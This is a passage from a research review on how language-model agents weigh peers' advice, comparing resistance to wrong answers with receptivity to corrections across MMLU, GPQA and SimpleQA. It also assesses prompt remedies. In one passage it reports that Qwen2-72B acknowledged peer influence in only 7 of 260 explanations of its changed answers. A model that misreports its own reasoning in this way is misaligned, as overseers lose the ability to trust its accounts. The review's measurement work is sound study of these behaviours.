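On a four-option test, an agent that guesses at random gets about a quarter of the questions right, and the two-sided test treats those correct guesses as knowledge. Hussain and Nielbo's models averaged 36.9% on GPQA. A model with that accuracy might know 15.9% of the answers and guess another 21% correctly, so guesses would make up 57% of its right answers. At the models' average accuracy on MMLU, the share would be about 12%. Abandoning a correct guess lowers accuracy as much as abandoning a known answer, but it is weaker evidence of whether peers can override what a model knows.

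Because some correct answers are guesses, Hussain and Nielbo separately examined correct answers that had not changed when one peer was wrong. On MMLU, four wrong peers reversed 14.7% of these answers and 73.4% of the other correct answers. On GPQA, the figures were 34.4% and 84.0%. Guessing therefore inflates the overall reversal rates but does not fully account for them.

The split is imperfect because it selects answers that models kept against one peer, then measures how often they keep those same answers against four. Models surely knew some of the answers they gave up against a single peer, so leaving those out overstates how firmly models hold to what they know. Hussain and Nielbo say that these runs did not record the probability each model gave its answer, which would have allowed a more direct check. Asking each question several times, with the options reordered each time, would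 also expose many guesses.

Some agents respond to advice with a third answer or decline to answer, and how researchers count these cases can change the result. On SimpleQA, Hussain and Nielbo's models kept 20% of their right answers, replaced 71% with the peers' wrong answer, and responded in some other way to the remaining 9%. Counting only the 71% as false alarms, rather than all 80%, raises *d*′ from 0.81 to 1.10. The choice matters less when agents that change their answers mostly copy the advice. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examined 82 cases in which a message led a model to change a right answer to a wrong one, and in 77 of them the model adopted the wrong answer given in the message.

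An agent that starts with a wrong answer can also move to a different wrong answer. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, when all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, models that had started with a wrong answer ended with the peers' answer 56.8% of the time. Resistance and receptivity don't measure this kind of change, and it doesn't affect the agent's accuracy. But several such agents would share the same mistake, and a vote among them would be less likely to reveal it.

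Agents sometimes change their answers just because they are asked again, regardless of what their peers propose. An agent that drops a wrong answer and picks at random from the other three options will be right a third of the time. Hussain and Nielbo had no condition with empty peer messages to measure such changes. Instead, they looked at which options agents switched to. On MMLU, 83.6% of switches were to the peers' option, far more than the third expected from random switching.

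*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* compares a model's answers to the same question with and without an upstream message. On 92 questions from a database benchmark, each paired with a wrong message, gpt-4o-mini answered 17 correctly without the message and only 6 of those 17 correctly with it. No answer changed from wrong to right, so random changes cannot account for much of the loss.

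Receptivity is also hard to measure in accurate agents because they give few wrong answers. An agent that gets 95% of 300 questions right has only 15 wrong answers. If it accepted corrections to 9 of them, its measured receptivity would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 25 points either way. Testing accurate agents requires many more questions or harder ones.

### How the advice reaches the agent

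Scripted peers let experimenters show every agent the same advice and obtain enough cases of both good and bad advice, but they leave out much of what happens in a team. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment and in Qu and colleagues', agents read one round of messages and could not ask a peer to explain. In live debates, agents produce their own mix of right and wrong advice, and each message may depend on what the agent wrote before. This makes the results more realistic but their causes harder to separate. Scripted tests are therefore best suited to comparing remedies, and live debates to checking whether the improvements persist.

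How often an agent accepts bad advice also depends on the content of the message. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* tested 500 cases in which GPT-4o had first answered correctly, drawn from questions on which peers' reasoning seemed to have misled agents before. In each case, a single peer proposed a wrong answer, which stayed the same while the reasoning varied. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64.4% of cases when the peer gave no reasoning, in 78.2% when the peer's reasoning did not support the answer, and in 87.0% when the reasoning was wrong but specific to the question.

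Hussain and Nielbo found that giving a reason had a much smaller effect, 2.1 points on MMLU, but the peers in their experiment always said that the answer "aligns with the standard interpretation", which could be said of any answer to any question. Real peers usually give specific arguments, so tests with bare answers probably overstate resistance. Qu and colleagues suggest that such tests may also understate receptivity, because a bare letter gives the agent little help with a question it couldn't solve.

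Most tests also use only one wording. Hussain and Nielbo used a single template for each condition, so they could not tell how much their rates depend on the wording. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) similarly criticizes tests of whether models give way to users, because each test fixes the number of turns, the content of the challenge and whether the challenge names an answer.

Dong and colleagues show that a question's wording can make a model look more cautious than it is. Most of their models seemed too reluctant to approve an action, and nearly all of the models they retested with five rephrasings still seemed so. The researchers then reversed the question, asking for instance whether using a tool was a mistake, so that "No" meant approval. For four of the 16 models tested this way, most of the apparent caution was a preference for the word "No". The same preference could make an agent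 look firm in a test that asks whether it accepts its peer's advice.

Thresholds are also hard to compare between tests. Dong and colleagues note that a threshold calculated from right-or-wrong labels depends on the test's mix of examples. A threshold of 0.5 on MMLU may not represent the same reluctance as 0.5 on GPQA, so changes in threshold are meaningful only when measured on the same questions.

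### What one-sided measures miss

Two common measures cover only resistance to bad advice. The first, the misinformation rate, is the share of questions on which a model adopts a false claim after an adversary argues for it, often over several rounds. The second is the drop in accuracy after a challenge such as "Are you sure?" According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, earlier researchers found that this question alone changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks.

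An agent that never changes an answer gets a perfect score on both. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained some copies of Llama-3.1-70B only to resist persuasion and others only to accept it, and their results show how misleading the scores can be.

| Version of Llama-3.1-70B | Misinformation adopted | Accuracy before challenge | Accuracy after challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
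| Trained only to resist | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Trained only to accept | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |

Training a model only to resist misinformation leaves its accuracy before the challenge 29 points below the original model's. Both measures still look good, since the model adopts far less misinformation and loses only 0.4 points when challenged. The damage varied greatly between training runs, so the 43.9% figure is a rough average.

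The measures also give conflicting results for training only to accept. This training made the model more gullible as measured by the misinformation rate, but cut the drop after "Are you sure?" from 33 points to 9.5. That question doesn't suggest another answer, so a model can keep its answer when challenged this way and still adopt almost anything a peer proposes.

A drop in accuracy also shows only the net change in correct answers. If a model changes 10% of its answers from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, its accuracy stays the same and the test shows no instability. Counting the two kinds of change separately fixes this, but challenging a model without suggesting an answer still doesn't measure how readily it accepts correct advice.

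### What a complete report should contain

A reader who wants to judge a remedy needs the following for each model, with and without the remedy:

- Solo accuracy, resistance and receptivity, with the number of questions behind each rate and its margin of error.
- Separate counts of answers kept, advice adopted, switches to some other answer, and refusals to answer.
- How often the agent changes its answer when asked again without advice, and when peers agree with an answer it got right.
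- *d*′ and the threshold, with the correction used for rates of 0% or 100%. If the two rates come from different questions, the report should say so.
- On multiple-choice tests, an estimate of how many right first answers were guesses.
- The exact prompts, including how many peers there were, whether they gave reasons and whether the agent could see its own first answer. Results for several wordings are much more informative than results for one.
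- For at least one live team, how often peers are wrong when the agent is right, and right when the agent is wrong. Without these two rates, nobody can work out what the remedy would do to that team's accuracy.

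## Whether agents are easier to mislead than to correct

A two-sided test can show which of the two errors a model makes more readily. Qu and colleagues concluded that models are easier to mislead than to correct. If that were true in general, showing agents one another's answers would spread more mistakes than it corrected. A model is easier to mislead than to correct when *R* + *P* in the accuracy formula is below 1. The four models Qu and colleagues studied averaged 0.89, but the 23 models Hussain and Nielbo studied averaged more than 1 on each of three tests.

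### The evidence for the claim

Qu and colleagues tested four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets, including logic puzzles, science questions and common misconceptions. Each model first answered alone. It then read answers from six scripted peers, each a single line with no reasons, such as "I am leaning toward (D)", and answered again.

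Qu and colleagues compared a mixed condition with two unanimous ones. In the mixed condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In one unanimous condition all six peers gave the right answer, and in the other all six gave the same wrong answer.

| Model | Harmful revision, mixed → all-wrong peers | Beneficial revision, mixed → all-correct peers |
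|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% → 95.5% | 55.6% → 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% → 79.6% | 44.0% → 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% → 61.3% | 24.4% → 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% → 18.4% | 3.2% → 5.0% |
| All four | 15.6% → 62.9% | 32.7% → 51.5% |

Overall, harmful revision rose by 47.3 points when peers were unanimously wrong, while beneficial revision rose by 18.8 points when they were unanimously right. When all six peers agreed, harmful revision was also more common than beneficial revision on each of the seven datasets.

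The models behind this average differed widely. Qwen almost always followed its peers, while Gemma rarely did. Mistral contradicts the paper's main finding, because right peers raised its beneficial revision by 15.5 points and wrong peers raised its harmful revision by only 9.6. Qwen was slightly more likely to accept unanimous right answers than unanimous wrong ones. Its beneficial revision still rose less than its harmful revision, because mixed peers had already corrected more than half of its errors, leaving less room for improvement.

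### How much the comparison explains

The mixed condition favours the right answer, which gets three votes, while each wrong option gets one. If a model starts out right, its answer therefore has more support than any other, which keeps harmful revision low. A model that starts out wrong has three peers giving it the right answer.

The two reported increases differ by 28.5 points. Of these, 17.1 come from the different starting rates (15.6% and 32.7%) and 11.4 from the different final rates (62.9% and 51.5%). The final rates determine a team's accuracy, and they differ much less than the increases do.

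The definitions also make models look easier to mislead. Any move away from a right answer counts as harmful, but a move away from a wrong answer counts as beneficial only if it ends on the right one. When all six peers were right, the models corrected 52.7% of their wrong answers, kept 27.4% and replaced 19.9% with another wrong answer. (These figures combine trials with and without authority labels, so they differ slightly from the table's.) The models therefore gave up 72.6% of their wrong answers, compared with 63.9% of their right answers when all six peers were wrong.

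Qu and colleagues also point to the difficulty of the questions a model first missed, but earlier work suggests that models should be easier to sway on difficult questions. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models conformed more when they were less confident in their first answers. Llama-3-8B also tended to conform more in MMLU subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.777 across the 57 subjects. On factual questions, they tested only those the model had first answered correctly, so their result doesn't show that hard questions are easier to correct. But it fits the finding that models gave up wrong answers more often than right ones.

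In Qu and colleagues' results, a model whose first answer was wrong switched to its peers' answer 56.8% of the time when they were all wrong and 52.7% of the time when they were all right. Difficulty cannot explain why the right answer did no better, since both figures come from the same questions, which the model had first missed. Models probably accepted a different wrong answer more than 56.8% of the time, because the experimenters chose the peers' wrong option at random and it may sometimes have matched the model's own, leaving nothing to switch to.

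When the peers were mixed, only 20.7% of wrong answers changed to a different wrong answer, so the models' mistakes converged mainly because the peers agreed.

### Other tests that offer both kinds of advice

A model may change its answer even without peers. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports tests of six models that read an unattributed assertion such as "The answer is X". The rate of harmful revision was 66.5% when the assertion was wrong, and the rate of beneficial revision was 63.1% when it was right. Asking again without the assertion produced harmful revision in 10.3% of cases, and adding text of similar length produced it in 19.7%. The assertion thus had a large effect of its own, and it misled models at nearly the same rate as it corrected them.

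In an earlier experiment, most models were easier to correct than to mislead. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice questions on logic and language, and tested 12 models alongside six scripted peers who gave answers without reasons. Unanimous wrong peers overturned an average of 40.3% of the models' right answers, while unanimous right peers corrected 56.4% of their wrong ones. GPT-4o gave up 24.4% of its right answers and corrected 53.0% of its wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B was the only model easier to mislead, giving up 35.3% of its right answers and correcting 32.3% of its wrong ones.

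Some of BenchForm's tasks have only two possible answers, so any change from a wrong answer is a correction, which makes beneficial revision more likely. Some models also ran at settings that allow random variation, so a few answers would have changed even without peers. Even so, BenchForm's results make it unlikely that a lack of reasons alone explains the asymmetry Qu and colleagues found, because BenchForm's peers gave no reasons either.

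One BenchForm model, Llama-3.1-70B, tended to go against its peers' advice. It answered 64.1% of the questions correctly alone, 45.4% when its peers were right and 73.7% when they were wrong. The effect was strongest on a task that asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, where its accuracy was 57.7% alone, 8.3% with right peers and 96.7% with wrong ones. Over the whole test, it abandoned only 9.2% of its right answers when its peers were wrong, the lowest rate of the 12 models. A test with only wrong peers would therefore have made this contrarian model look like the best at resisting bad advice.

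The results of the two experiments differ most for Gemma-2-9B. In BenchForm, it gave up 60.9% of its right answers and accepted 79.4% of the corrections. In Qu and colleagues' test, the figures were 18.4% and 5.0%. The questions differed, and BenchForm used a compressed version of the model. The prompts also differed in an important way, because Qu and colleagues left the model's first answer in the conversation, whereas in BenchForm the model saw its peers' answers but no earlier answer of its own.

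### What changes when a model sees its own answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London tested the effect of showing a model its first answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, then told it what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was. This second prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx".

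When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 85.0% of the time if that answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible. Gemma wasn't merely copying the visible answer, since in an easier task about even numbers it changed a wrong answer displayed as its own 74.5% of the time. The bias toward the displayed answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to a different model.

Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight. Suppose an agent has confidence *p* in its answer to a two-option question and an adviser with accuracy *q* chooses the other option. If their errors are independent, the chance that the agent is right becomes

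*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*]

This is below one half only when *p* is less than *q*, so an ideal agent should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched at much higher levels of confidence.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | An ideal agent switches below this confidence | Gemma switched more than half the time below this confidence |
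|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question provides no information, and the prompt described 50% as random chance. Gemma still usually followed such an adviser when Gemma's own confidence was below 77%. Averaged over all stated accuracies, opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence by about 2.6 times the ideal amount, while supporting advice raised it by about 1.1 times the ideal.

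This excessive response makes a model easier both to mislead and to correct, and it reduces discernment. Gemma's confidence was a good guide to whether its answer was right, so a well-placed threshold would let it keep most right answers and give up most wrong ones. When the threshold rises to 96%, many right answers fall below it, and the model gives those up too.

Showing a model its first answer has the opposite effect, making it less likely to change that answer, as Deutsch and Gerard's experiment with written answers suggested it might. This may be why Gemma-2-9B rarely accepted corrections in Qu and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is only suggestive, because the DeepMind and UCL researchers tested a newer Gemma model and combined the results for right and wrong first answers. Their main results also come from one model, although GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same effect.

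Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models defer too readily to opposing advice. Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence against this. They compared four models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and all four conformed less afterwards. Developers often combine instruction tuning with training on human preferences, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

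### Who gives the advice

A label can change a model's answer even when it provides no evidence that the advice is right. Qu and colleagues gave one of the six peers a title such as "team leader" or "research director". When the peers disagreed, the title raised the rate of harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered the rate of beneficial revision from 32.7% to 30.4%. When the peers were unanimous, it raised both rates by 2 to 3 percentage points. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* reports that attributing a wrong answer to experts misled all six models more often than giving it without a source.

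Qu and colleagues also had titled peers argue for one answer and untitled peers argue for the opposing one. As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, the rate at which models switched to the titled peers' answer rose by about 30 points when that answer was right and 28 points when it was wrong. The experiment can't separate the effect of the titles, to which Qu and colleagues attribute the increase, from the effect of the vote count, because each extra title also moved one vote to the titled side. Still, models responded almost equally to stronger support for right and wrong answers, which is further evidence against a general tendency to be easier to mislead than to correct.

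Even an arbitrary group name can affect a model's response. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 open-weight models on nine tasks, with seven peers that all gave the same wrong answer. Without group labels, the models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time. The researchers then labeled the model and its peers as AI or human, by model family, or as Group Blue or Group Green.

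On average, models followed the wrong majority 16.7% of the time when it belonged to their own group and 7.6% when it belonged to another. The meaningless colour labels reduced outsiders' influence the most, to 4.2%. Human majorities were an exception, since models followed them 11.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate without labels.

Conforming less to another group looks like better judgment in this experiment only because the majority was always wrong. A model that discounts an answer because it comes from Group Green would presumably discount a right answer from that group too. Soffer and colleagues similarly note that the models were discounting the source rather than checking the facts.

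A peer who gave the right answer did not reliably help the model resist a wrong majority. Conformity hardly changed when this peer belonged to the same group as the majority, and it rose to 21.4% when the majority shared the model's group and the peer did not. In Asch's experiments, a partner who answered correctly greatly reduced errors, and such a peer also helped Hussain and Nielbo's models somewhat. Zhu and colleagues reduced conformity by adding a peer who gave a different wrong answer. Whether dissent helps an agent may therefore depend on how the prompt identifies the dissenter.

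Claims about competence also shift answers. In Soffer and colleagues' tests, models followed a wrong majority 19.6% of the time when the prompt described its members as safety-aligned and 6.2% when it described them as not safety-aligned. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma switched answers more often when the prompt stated a higher accuracy for the adviser. The adviser did not exist, and Gemma had no evidence of its accuracy beyond the prompt, although switching more often would be sensible if the stated figure were true.

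Findings conflict on whether confident wording makes peers more persuasive. Zhu and colleagues found that confident peers were more persuasive than peers who stated the same answer neutrally, whereas Hussain and Nielbo found that claims of certainty made peers less persuasive. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, peers' expressions of doubt made Gemma and Llama less likely to conform but made Mistral and Qwen more likely to. Designers therefore cannot assume that toning down peers' messages will affect every model in the same way.

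A peer's track record is better evidence than its title, but models may use it badly. Weng and colleagues showed models five earlier questions that the same peers had answered, without saying which answers were right. When the peers had been right before but were wrong on the current question, five large models lost an average of 31.3% of their right answers, compared with 23.5% without the history.

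When the peers had been wrong before but were now right, the models lost 47.2%, even though all six peers now gave the same answer the model had given alone. An agent that judged the answer on its merits would have kept it, but the models often rejected it after seeing the peers' earlier wrong answers.

A designer also can't rely on a model to report what changed its answer. Weng and colleagues asked two models to explain cases in which the models had followed their peers to a right or wrong answer. Llama-3-70B acknowledged the peers' influence in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2-72B did so in only 7 of 260.

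### Step-by-step reasoning and reflection

Qu and colleagues tested two common prompts that might help a model judge advice. In one, they told the model to think step by step before each answer. In the other, they let the model answer after seeing its peers' messages, then asked it to reflect on the whole conversation and answer again.

| Prompt | Harmful revision, all-wrong peers | Beneficial revision, all-correct peers | *R* + *P* |
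|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 63.9% | 52.7% | 0.89 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 36.5% | 32.5% | 0.96 |
| Reflection | 41.2% | 33.4% | 0.92 |

Both prompts prevented many harmful revisions, but also many beneficial ones. They still raised *R* + *P* because these models had been giving up so many right answers, whereas the reflection prompt that Hussain and Nielbo tested on MMLU did not raise it. With either prompt, a model that listens to an equally accurate peer would therefore be more accurate than it would be unprompted. But *R* + *P* stays below 1, so the model would do better still by ignoring the peer.

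Step-by-step reasoning and reflection mainly made the models more reluctant to accept advice. The threshold for accepting advice, calculated from these rates, rises from −0.21 to 0.40 with step-by-step reasoning and to 0.33 with reflection. Sensitivity (*d*′), which measures how well the models distinguish correct from misleading advice, stays slightly below zero, moving from −0.29 to −0.11 and −0.21, respectively. It is negative partly because switches to a third answer count against the model. All these values are approximate because they average very different models. The models also used step-by-step reasoning for their first answers, which may have changed which questions each model first got right.

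The prompts seem to have made the models less willing to change their answers, in different ways. When prompted to reason step by step, models kept 50.3% of their wrong answers against six peers who had the right one, up from 27.4%. Qu and colleagues suggest that the models relied on their earlier reasoning, which remained in the conversation. This would resemble the effect Kumaran and colleagues found when a model could see its own answer, except that here the model could also see its written argument.

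After reflection, models often returned to their first answer. Reflection undid 41.1% of harmful revisions made when all peers were wrong and 27.7% of beneficial revisions made when all peers were correct, so it favoured right answers somewhat. But beneficial revisions fell by more than these reversals explain, probably because models replaced some corrections with a third answer.

The same kind of prompt can also affect two models in opposite ways. Weng and colleagues asked models to double-check their answers in the tests where previously reliable peers were now wrong. With this prompt, Llama-3-70B lost 22.8% of its right answers, down from 44.4%, but Qwen2-72B lost 45.0%, up from 30.5%, because it tended to adopt the majority's answer when it reconsidered.

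Soffer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced conformity to an unlabelled wrong majority from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effects of group labels. The peer majority was wrong in every trial, so the experiment could not show whether the models had also become less likely to accept a correction.

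## What instructions to stand firm cost

The two prompts that Qu and colleagues tested made four small models reject correct advice along with misleading advice. Hussain and Nielbo tested six remedies in larger models for the same tradeoff. On MMLU and GPQA, all five remedies that asked for an immediate answer lowered the rate of accepting correct advice more than they raised the rate of rejecting misleading advice. Having the model reason first raised both rates on questions whose answers it could work out, but not reliably on others.

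### How the experiment worked

The 23 models belong to 19 families, have 14 to 70 billion total parameters, and came out between 2023 and 2026. Each model first answered 14,042 MMLU questions, 427 GPQA questions and 4,326 SimpleQA questions alone. Of the 18 further conditions, five applied different kinds of pressure from wrong peers, one tested receptivity without a remedy, and 12 tested the six remedies, each once with wrong peers and once with correct ones. Altogether the models gave more than a million graded answers.

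Except in the reasoning condition, the experimenters wanted immediate answers, so they limited replies to multiple-choice questions to a single letter and turned off thinking mode in models that had one. The exception was gpt-oss-20b, which always reasons before it answers. For SimpleQA, GPT-4o-mini wrote a plausible wrong answer for the peers to give, and Llama-3.3-70B graded the replies.

### How models respond without a remedy

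The models were less resistant and more receptive on the tests where they knew less.

| Four peers who agree, no remedy | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo accuracy | about 75% | 36.9% | 9.4% |
| Resistance | 74.9% | 41.1% | 17.8% |
| Receptivity | 59.6% | 70.0% | 94.3% |

Hussain and Nielbo point out that an agent with no evidence of its own should accept its peers' answers, as the models did on SimpleQA. It has no way to check a date or a name.

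The next table gives the share of right answers that models exchanged for the peers' wrong one.

| Wrong peers' messages | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three wrong peers and one correct | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers, answer only | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong peers, claiming certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong peers, one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

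Larger numbers of wrong peers did more damage on every test, but the effect of a one-line reason varied between models. Adding a reason made 14 of the 23 models yield more on MMLU, 12 on GPQA and 16 on SimpleQA.

On the two multiple-choice tests, models that were more accurate on their own tended to give up fewer of their right answers, while model size was almost unrelated to yielding. The correlation between solo accuracy and the share of right answers given up was −0.64 on MMLU and −0.49 on GPQA, compared with 0.01 and 0.10 for the number of parameters in use at a time. On SimpleQA, the correlation with accuracy was only −0.17, presumably because knowing many facts doesn't help a model check one particular fact. Yi-1.5-34B-Chat gave up the smallest share of its right answers on both multiple-choice tests (1.8% on MMLU and 10.1% on GPQA), but it gave up 63.0% on SimpleQA. Peers overturned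 77.5% of right SimpleQA answers that were numbers and 59.8% of those that named a person.

Weng and colleagues found that larger models were more independent. They measured the share of right answers a model kept both when previously reliable peers were wrong and when previously unreliable peers were right. This share rose from 19.6% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 to 57.6% for the 72-billion version. Comparing versions of one model holds much of the training constant, unlike a comparison across 19 families.

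### Six remedies

The first remedy changes what the peers say. The other five leave the peers unanimous and add an instruction for the model:

- Devil's Advocate: three peers agree, and the fourth gives a different wrong answer.
- Question Distillation: concentrate on the question and the facts behind it, and disregard how the peers present their answers.
- Empowered Persona: act as a confident expert who relies on its own knowledge and doesn't defer to others merely because they agree.
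- Reflection: think the question over again on its merits before answering.
- Anchored Reconsideration: decide on the merits, and switch only for a specific reason to believe the peers are right.
- Reasoning first: work through the question step by step, then answer.

Zhu and colleagues proposed the first two and Weng and colleagues the next two. Hussain and Nielbo wrote the last two themselves.

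Neither earlier paper counted rejecting correct advice as a drawback of its remedies. On factual questions, Zhu and colleagues gave peers no mistakes to correct, so their tests could not show whether models would reject a valid correction. Weng and colleagues measured how often models followed correct peers and noted that this could be useful, but their results tables mark lower values as better. Their persona prompts made two large models follow both correct and wrong peers less often, which Weng and colleagues reported as a success.

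Hussain and Nielbo also changed two of the remedies they borrowed. Zhu and colleagues had found that when Llama-3-8B conformed, its attention (the weight a model gives to each part of its input) fell heavily on the peers' repeated answers. Their version of Question Distillation therefore replaced the list of answers with one sentence reporting what everyone had chosen. Hussain and Nielbo used the same name for a different remedy, which kept the list and added an instruction. Reflection was originally a second turn in which the model double-checked an answer it had already given. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, it was a one-sentence instruction to reconsider, and the model had to reply with one letter, so it had no room to write anything else.

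### What each remedy changed

The table shows the change from the condition without a remedy, in percentage points.

| Remedy | MMLU resistance | MMLU receptivity | GPQA resistance | GPQA receptivity | SimpleQA resistance | SimpleQA receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
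| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 | +5.4 | −6.4 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 | +10.0 | −8.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 | +5.1 | −5.6 |
| Reasoning first | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 | +5.9 | −7.3 |

Devil's Advocate helped the least, and on MMLU it lowered resistance in 14 of the 23 models. Like the earlier condition in which the fourth peer was correct, it breaks the peers' unanimity and leaves three wrong peers, but only the correct dissenter clearly helped models keep their answers. Breaking unanimity therefore did little unless the dissenter was right, and a designer who knew which peer was right would not need a dissenter.

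Hussain and Nielbo designed Anchored Reconsideration to favour neither the model's own answer nor the majority's, and so avoid trading receptivity for resistance. On MMLU, it still lowered receptivity by 10.7 points while raising resistance by 4.9. This may be partly because the model needs a specific reason to adopt its peers' answer but not to keep its own.

When an agent and its peer are equally accurate, a remedy helps only if it raises *R* + *P*. The changes in *R* and *P* for each test add up as follows.

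| Change in *R* + *P*, in points | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | −2.2 | −4.4 | −0.9 |
| Question Distillation | −0.7 | −1.5 | +1.3 |
| Empowered Persona | −5.0 | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| Reflection | −7.4 | −7.7 | +2.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | −5.8 | −6.6 | −0.5 |
| Reasoning first | +4.8 | −5.3 | −1.4 |

So when agents are equally accurate, reasoning first is the only remedy that would help on MMLU, and none would help on GPQA. The SimpleQA changes are all too small to rely on. If an agent and its peer are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the MMLU change from reasoning first would raise the agent's accuracy by about 0.9 points.

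Question Distillation sacrifices the least correct advice for the resistance it gains to misleading advice. On MMLU, it raises accuracy if the agent is right in more than 53% of the disagreements in which only one side is right. For Reflection, Empowered Persona and Anchored Reconsideration, the threshold is between 66% and 69%. An agent that is slightly more accurate than its peers might therefore improve with Question Distillation but lose accuracy with the other three.

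### One line through six points

Hussain and Nielbo plotted resistance against receptivity for the five immediate-answer remedies and for no remedy. On each test, the six points lie close to a straight downward line, which they call a resistance–receptivity frontier. The line accounts for 88% of the variation in resistance on MMLU, 80% on GPQA and 90% on SimpleQA. In their view, the choice of remedy determines the position along the line, and no remedy gets above it.

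The slope of the line gives the receptivity lost for each point of resistance gained. Refitting the line to the published averages gives a loss of about 2.1 points on MMLU, 1.7 on GPQA and 0.9 on SimpleQA. For an agent with an equally accurate peer, a one-point gain in resistance offsets a one-point loss in receptivity, so standing firmer is a net loss on the first two tests and roughly neutral on the third. The same line implies that such an agent would gain on MMLU from an instruction to be more open to its peers. None of the six remedies includes such an instruction, so the prediction is untested.

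Signal detection analysis likewise shows that the models became harder to persuade but no better at telling correct advice from misleading advice. Sensitivity (*d*′) on MMLU is 0.91 without a remedy and between 0.80 and 0.94 with the five immediate-answer remedies. Reflection raises the threshold for accepting advice from 0.21 to 0.54.

Six averages are weak evidence for a general law. A line's height and slope can both be adjusted, so a fairly close fit to six points isn't surprising. The remedies were also mostly meant to make models yield less, and any set of prompts that changes a general willingness to yield will produce a downward slope. The slopes within individual models are better evidence. They were negative in 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and in all 23 on the other two tests.

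The "frontier" is a line fitted through the middle of the points, not a limit, and some remedies lie above it. Question Distillation has about 1.9 points more resistance on MMLU than the line predicts, and Empowered Persona has about 2.3 points more on GPQA. Reasoning first, the only remedy credited with rising above the line on MMLU, is 3.3 points above it. Differences of this size could come from chance or from the wording, and each remedy had only one wording. The results support the weaker conclusion that the instructions tested so far mostly raise one rate by lowering the other.

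### Why an instruction does not make an agent selective

According to Hussain and Nielbo, telling an agent to trust itself more makes it resist correct advice as well as misleading advice, because it can't tell correct peers from mistaken ones.

But a model can have some sense of how likely its own answer is to be right, and an instruction could in principle help it stand firm when sure and yield when unsure. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu (2026) examined how far this could go. To block only the harmful changes to its answers, an agent would have to know which of its first answers were right.

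Hu, a co-author of the paper by Qu and colleagues, measured this knowledge in models from six families, using signals such as the model's stated confidence, the probability it gave its answer, and its internal activity. Given a right answer and a wrong answer from the same model, the best signal rated the right one higher 64% to 89% of the time, depending on the model and the test, compared with 50% for guessing. A filter that used such signals caught about 95% of harmful changes but also blocked most of the beneficial ones. Combining three of the signals worked no better than the best one alone.

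In a second experiment, Hu shifted the internal activity of several models along the direction that separates their right answers from their wrong ones, to make them more or less confident in their own answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, harmful and beneficial changes rose and fell together, to within a percentage point. If this direct intervention can't separate the two, an instruction in the prompt seems unlikely to do so.

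The limit is less restrictive than Hu suggests, however. A signal that is right 89% of the time is far better than chance. When Hu pushed Qwen2.5-3B hard, harmful changes fell to 35% of their usual rate, while beneficial ones fell only to 69%. Both rates had started near 100%, so the push prevented about twice as large a share of harmful changes as of beneficial ones. With an equally accurate peer, that is a good trade if the push does no other damage, though Hu rejects it as a remedy because many beneficial changes are still lost. The result comes from a single small model, and Hu counts any move away from a wrong answer as beneficial, even a move to another wrong answer.

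Another of Hu's results may explain why Anchored Reconsideration fails. Hu collected the reasons that Qwen2.5-7B gave for 452 changes of answer and trained a classifier to identify the harmful changes from the wording, but it did no better than chance. A model asked for a specific reason to switch can apparently find one whether or not switching is right. However, the classifier used only word frequencies, so it might have missed differences that a careful reader would see.

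### Where reasoning improves both rates

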